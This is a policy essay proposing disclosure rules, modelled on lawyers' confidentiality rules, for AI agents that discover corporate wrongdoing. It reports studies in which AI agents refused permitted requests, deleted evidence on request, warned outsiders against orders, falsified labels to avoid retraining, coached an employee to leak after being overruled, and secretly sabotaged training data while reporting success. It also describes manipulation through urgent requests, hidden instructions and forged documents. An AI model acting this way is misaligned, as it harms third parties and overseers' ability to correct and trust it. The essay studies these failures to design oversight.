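### A list for the agent

Researchers have put AI agents in similar situations without deciding what a good agent would do. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of agents that cover up crimes for a company, criticises two tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that checks models for deception, for this omission. The tests measured whether a model would secretly report illegal activity to the authorities, but did not specify whether it should. With a written list, testers could at least compare the model's behaviour with an agreed answer.

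A list modelled on Rule 1.6(b) might begin with the agent's ordinary duty to keep the company's information confidential unless the company agrees to a disclosure. Four exceptions would follow.

1. The agent may ask a named human adviser, who must keep the company's secrets, how these rules apply to anything it has found.
2. It may tell a public authority what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, whoever or whatever would cause it.
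3. If the company has used a document that the agent prepared to defraud someone, the agent may tell the victim what is necessary to prevent or reduce a substantial financial loss.
4. It may disclose what a law or court order requires.

Before using the exceptions for injury or fraud, the agent must check what it can, raise the matter with someone in the company with the power to fix it, and consult the adviser. It may skip a step only if the delay would probably lead to someone's death.

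The agent's list omits the lawyers' exceptions for their own disputes and for changing firms, because the agent has no fee to collect and no career. Its fraud exception covers only documents the agent prepared, because the ABA's wording would seldom prevent an agent that handles all of a company's paperwork from disclosing.

A company could write such a list into its contract with the agent's supplier. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) drafted a sample contract of this kind, with a separate file of spending limits and approved vendors, and tested GPT-4o mini against it in 47 scenarios. The model did very well on duties that are easy to check, such as asking for confirmation. Its more interesting failure was refusing requests that the contract allowed. Because the model is old and small, the method matters more than the scores.

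### The five discoveries under the list

The contaminated wells are close to the official comment's example of toxic waste in a town's water supply, so the injury exception applies if people are drinking the water. The agent should check that first. The company's files may show which wells the town uses and whether anyone has told the water authority. The agent should then take the results to someone above the plant manager and tell the adviser. Illnesses might take years to appear, but if people are drinking the solvent every day, the agent can reasonably spend a day or two on persuasion but not a month.

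If the company still does nothing, the agent may tell the authority which wells contain the solvent, how much the laboratory found and when. It should leave out the plant manager's emails and the company's estimate of what lawsuits would cost. Those would help residents sue but would not make the water safer.

The loan falls under the fraud exception, because the bank relied on invoices the agent prepared. The agent must refuse to prepare more and should report the problem to someone above the finance director. If the directors will not correct the invoices by Friday, and the agent has consulted the adviser, it may send the bank a list of invoice numbers and ask it not to rely on them. This works like a noisy withdrawal, except that the agent stays in its job, and it should be enough to stop the last $1 million from being paid out. The agent may say where the other $3 million went only if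 the bank could still recover some of it and needs to know.

If the finance director had instead used a false valuation from an outside surveyor, and the agent had only filed it, no exception would apply. This is hard on the bank, but a looser condition would let the agent report almost any financial offence in the company.

The clerk has no exception either. Like Alton Logan, she is in prison for someone else's crime, and the exception for bodily harm does not clearly cover imprisonment. Logan's case was harder in one respect, because the guilty man was the lawyers' client. Here the agent's principal is the company, which the warehouse manager stole from, so telling the directors breaches no confidence. They can agree to give the memo to the clerk's lawyer. If they withhold it because they fear she will sue, the agent has to stay silent while she serves her sentence. Adding the Massachusetts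 exception for wrongful imprisonment would allow the agent to disclose the memo, and it would not need to disclose anything else.

The rival forged the report about the school because it seems the most urgent of the five. Anyone who reads a published list of exceptions can work out what kind of document will make the agent call the authorities. They can also work out how to rush the agent, since a danger to children is the best excuse for skipping the checks.

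The agent's one good check is to look for the laboratory's bill in the books it keeps. Both genuine reports have a matching bill and payment, and the school report has neither. But laboratories sometimes bill late, and a careful forger would send a bill too. Writing to the laboratory would not help if the agent used the address in the forged email. The adviser could look up the laboratory's telephone number, call, and expose the forgery in ten minutes.

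Planted evidence can also keep an agent quiet. The plant manager might add a clean retest of the two poisoned wells to the files, or an email claiming that the water authority already knows. The agent would then reasonably but wrongly believe that nobody needed a warning.

A human bookkeeper can fall for forgeries too, but AI agents have a further weakness. Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that outsiders can only try to persuade a human agent, whereas they can hide instructions to an AI agent in the documents it reads. They cite tests in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal details after someone other than their owner made the request sound urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it ought to consult its owner before obeying a stranger, but obeyed without asking. So besides instructing the agent to consult first,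 the company should set up its email so that the agent cannot write to a public authority until the adviser approves the message.

The plant closure may hurt more people than the other discoveries combined, but the list has no exception for lawful hardship. Leaking the plan would probably not keep the plant open, so the exception for preventing reasonably certain death would not apply, even if unemployment shortens lives enough to make some deaths reasonably certain. American law already requires many large employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a closure, so an agent that leaked the plan a year early would be substituting its own judgement for the legislature's.

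### The outcome under a standard and under a ban

An open standard would let the agent disclose information whenever doing so protected an interest more important than the company's, which is roughly the Restatement of Agency's rule for ordinary agents. A ban would stop the agent from telling outsiders about any of the five discoveries on its own initiative, as OpenAI's October 2025 rules do.

| Discovery | Drafted list | Open standard | Ban |
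|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent in the wells | The water authority gets the results if the company won't act | Probably the same, perhaps with more of the file | The agent objects, and the town depends on a person to speak |
| Fraudulent loan | The bank learns which invoices to ignore | The agent weighs the bank's loss against the harm to the company | The agent refuses to prepare more invoices |
| Clerk in prison | Only the directors learn of the memo | The agent probably tells her lawyer | Only the directors learn of the memo |
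| Forged school report | The adviser's phone call exposes it | A false alarm is likely if the agent acts alone | The agent raises no alarm outside |
| Plant closure | The agent stays silent | The agent might warn the workers | The agent stays silent |

The standard gives the clerk her best chance, but it makes the agent's behaviour hard to predict. *Why did my model do that?* describes a model asked to improve an email seeking investment in a company in Myanmar. The model found a legal review showing that the company's main client used the product to watch and target a whole population. Sometimes it added a warning to the email, sometimes it refused to continue, and sometimes it just improved the email.

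*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variation in a simulated case resembling the fraudulent loan. A founder named Marcus was closing his start-up and asked the agent on his laptop to tell investors that $180,000 was left to distribute. The files showed that he had paid himself $35,000. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the notices and later deleted the payment from the accounts when he asked. In another, it refused to send them. In a third, it sent them, found stronger evidence of fraud, told the lawyer handling the closure, and warned investors after Marcus had ordered it to stop.

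Lynch and colleagues think the agent should have refused to help any further, because a warning is irreversible and the agent might be wrong about its user. This argument is persuasive for the message to the investors. The message to the lawyer is easier to defend if she was acting for the company, since it then resembles a report to the directors. In their tests, too much loyalty was the more common failure. Six of the 13 models, in most of their runs, altered records that could have been evidence against Marcus. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, so these rates do not apply to ordinary office work.

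A ban works well for the forged report and the closure. But it harms the town, the bank and possibly the clerk, none of whom chose the agent or agreed to its rules.

### What a lawyer has and the agent lacks

A lawyer who hears about the wells can visit them, telephone the laboratory and question the plant manager. The agent mostly knows only what reaches its files but, unlike the lawyer, it can compare every invoice and email in the company within minutes. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers could probably train models to investigate suspicious evidence and match their reports to the strength of that evidence, but have not yet tried to do this well. The company would have to limit such investigations, since an agent that searched personnel files on a hunch would endanger the staff.

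A lawyer who discloses too much can lose a licence, and one who joins in a fraud can go to prison. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. The agent won't protect the finance director to keep a fee, as OPM's law firm may have done for its largest client, but it also won't check the school report twice for fear of a disciplinary board. A person or company has to answer for the agent's mistakes. That could be the developer that trained the model, the supplier that connected it to the email system or the chemical company itself.

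Resignation ends a lawyer's part in a fraud and can warn the victim. The nearest equivalent for a model is leaving the conversation. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models several ways to leave continuations of real conversations. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. This range suggests that whether an agent "resigns" depends a lot on how its developer offers the exit.

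Leaving also achieves much less than resigning. The finance director could start a new session, where a copy of the agent with no memory of the false invoices would continue working on them, and the bank would hear nothing. An exit would be more useful if using it automatically sent the adviser a note.

Lynne Dickison, who feared that her client would have a family killed, could call the Oregon State Bar for advice. A bookkeeping agent has no similar body to consult. This is probably the easiest of the four gaps to fill, because the company can appoint someone to answer the agent's questions.

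### "May" with a thousand copies

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so a rule that they "may" disclose something acts as a general policy. If a thousand lawyers in different towns each learned of a poisoned well and 60% chose to speak, about 600 towns would be warned. If a thousand companies' agents all ran on one model and made the same discovery, nearly all the towns or hardly any would be warned, depending on how the developer had trained the model.

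Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a forged report that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others. A criminal who finds wording that works can reuse it on every company that has the same agent. With lawyers, a report that fools one may not fool the next, who might know the laboratory or distrust the sender.

Copies of a model do not always respond the same way, as GPT-5.5's three responses to Marcus show, but this variation is a poor substitute for a lawyer's discretion. Lawyers who disagree have each considered the client and the danger, and can be asked to explain their decisions. The copies' responses to almost the same files may differ because of a small change in wording or chance, and whether the town is warned should not depend on either.

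A better rule would require the agent to consult the adviser when its evidence appears to fit an exception, and let the adviser decide whether to tell anyone outside. The exceptions for injury and fraud would then give permission to a person, who could weigh the directors' promises against the danger to the town and would have to answer for the decision.

### A person to ask

The lawyers' exception for legal advice suits AI agents better than the others because it requires the least of the agent. The agent can consult an adviser without being sure that anyone will die. If it is wrong about the school, the adviser spends ten minutes on the phone and the company's secrets stay inside a confidential relationship. The adviser also has much of what the agent lacks, including a way to check facts and a job or licence to lose.

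An outside lawyer in this role would already have a duty of secrecy, with exceptions, under Rule 1.6, but those exceptions would not cover every disclosure on the agent's list. Under the ABA's wording, the lawyer could warn the water authority but normally not the bank, because the finance director did not use the lawyer's services to get the loan. In most states, the lawyer also could not help the clerk. The company would therefore have to agree to these other disclosures in advance, and it is uncertain whether such general consent would count as "informed" for a fraud that nobody had yet discovered.

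Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, written for people who run companies' compliance programmes, asks whether a report from an AI is more like an employee's complaint or an automatic alert from anti-fraud software. The agent needs no protection from retaliation, so in that respect its message is like an alert. But alerts can sit in a queue for weeks, and a message about poisoned water should be handled like a serious complaint, with a named person who investigates, records the result and replies.

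A human observer may matter more when an AI does the work. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, start from earlier experiments in which people were more likely to request profitable misconduct from an AI agent than from a human, and AI agents were more likely to comply. In their own experiment, participants told an agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy when it reported the results of dice rolls, and a charity could lose money from false reports. They conclude that outside observers who can blow the whistle can contain the harm. Reporting dice rolls is very different from applying for a bank loan, but the finance director may well find it easier to ask software for a false invoice than to ask a bookkeeper who might be shocked.

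Tests of reporting channels have had mixed results. In experiments with eight leading models, coding agents that ran into broken tests cheated less when they had both a tool for reporting the fault and a written rule against cheating. Their reports also helped to reveal the faults. However, *Do AI models want to be monitored?* found that when models had an incentive to use tools for reporting their own misbehaviour, they reported too many minor cases and never reported the most serious ones. An agent may be franker about the plant manager than about itself, but the loan involves its own invoices, so this failure could keep the adviser from hearing about the fraud.

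Giving an agent a permitted way to object can also reduce dishonesty without ending it. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had obeyed its instructions. They first told the models that an honest label would help train away refusals that many of the models approved of. Several Claude models usually gave the false label. When they could decline to answer, they mostly declined, but some still gave false labels. So the adviser should not assume that an agent with a good channel for objecting will always use it honestly.

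### When the adviser says no

The hardest case for the channel is when the adviser or the directors hear the agent's concern and reject it. Lynch and colleagues simulated this too. They put Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, in a fictional version of Anthropic that was about to publish a misleading safety result. The company claimed that a new model resisted an attack with 150 examples, but Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed against the same attack with 15.

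Atlas told the team and then the company's leadership, who replied that they had seen the files and were confident in the result. Atlas accepted this at first. Then the model launched, a colleague resigned and the folder with the older test disappeared. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the software blocked the message. It gave the evidence to a junior employee named Jenny, explained how she could get it out and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. Nobody in the simulation had suggested leaking, but Jenny had approached Atlas several times, and it had warned her that she could lose her job.

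Besides blocking the chemical company's agent from writing to the authorities, the list therefore needs a rule that the agent may not urge or coach an employee to make a disclosure the agent could not make itself. The rule should still let the agent give employees documents they are entitled to see, because a chemist who asks for the well results may have a right to report them.

Lynch asked "who is accountable for what Claude just did?" in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026). Maury Shenk, who runs another AI company, warned in the same article that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. Atlas's instructions to do the right thing "even when it's hard" may have encouraged its behavior. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario repeatedly on 13 models. Direct leaks were rare, but the team had no reliable way to count the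 subtler coaching.

Another of their simulations suggests that silencing an agent is risky. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment, and the project's leader restricted its posting in the team's discussions. In one run it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. The simulation does not establish that the restriction caused the sabotage, but a company would be wise to let an overruled agent record its disagreement and decline the task.

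### Objections to the channel

A dishonest company could appoint an adviser who never says anything inconvenient. The trustee in the OPM bankruptcy thought even two honest experts had given the worst possible advice, and the chemical company could easily find worse experts. A law could require the adviser to be independent of management and to keep a record of each report and reply. The record would make it harder for directors to claim later that they had never heard about the wells. For the same reason, some companies would refuse to set up a channel unless the law required one.

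The adviser could also get far too many reports. Suppose the agent at a large company handles 500,000 documents a day and raises a concern about one in a thousand. At 20 minutes each, those 500 reports would take about 21 people a full eight-hour day to read. Software could group the duplicates, but it might also bury the report about the wells among reports of late expense claims. The chemical company is much smaller. If its agent handled 5,000 documents a day, the adviser would get five reports, which would take less than two hours to read.

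Employees who have done nothing wrong may still dislike having an agent that reads all their email and can report them. It feels like surveillance, and some people will move awkward conversations to their personal phones. This is the familiar argument about candour, though it is weaker for accounts that the company has to show the agent anyway. Limiting reports to the harms on the list would keep employees' jokes and love affairs out of them.

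The most serious danger is that the adviser is ill, on holiday or slow to respond while people drink the water. A deputy would help, and the company could let the agent send unanswered reports of danger to life to the provider's reviewers, who may already refer threats to the authorities. But the reviewers would still have to decide from documents alone. A public inspector would be a better second adviser in a case of poisoned wells, because the inspector could test the water.
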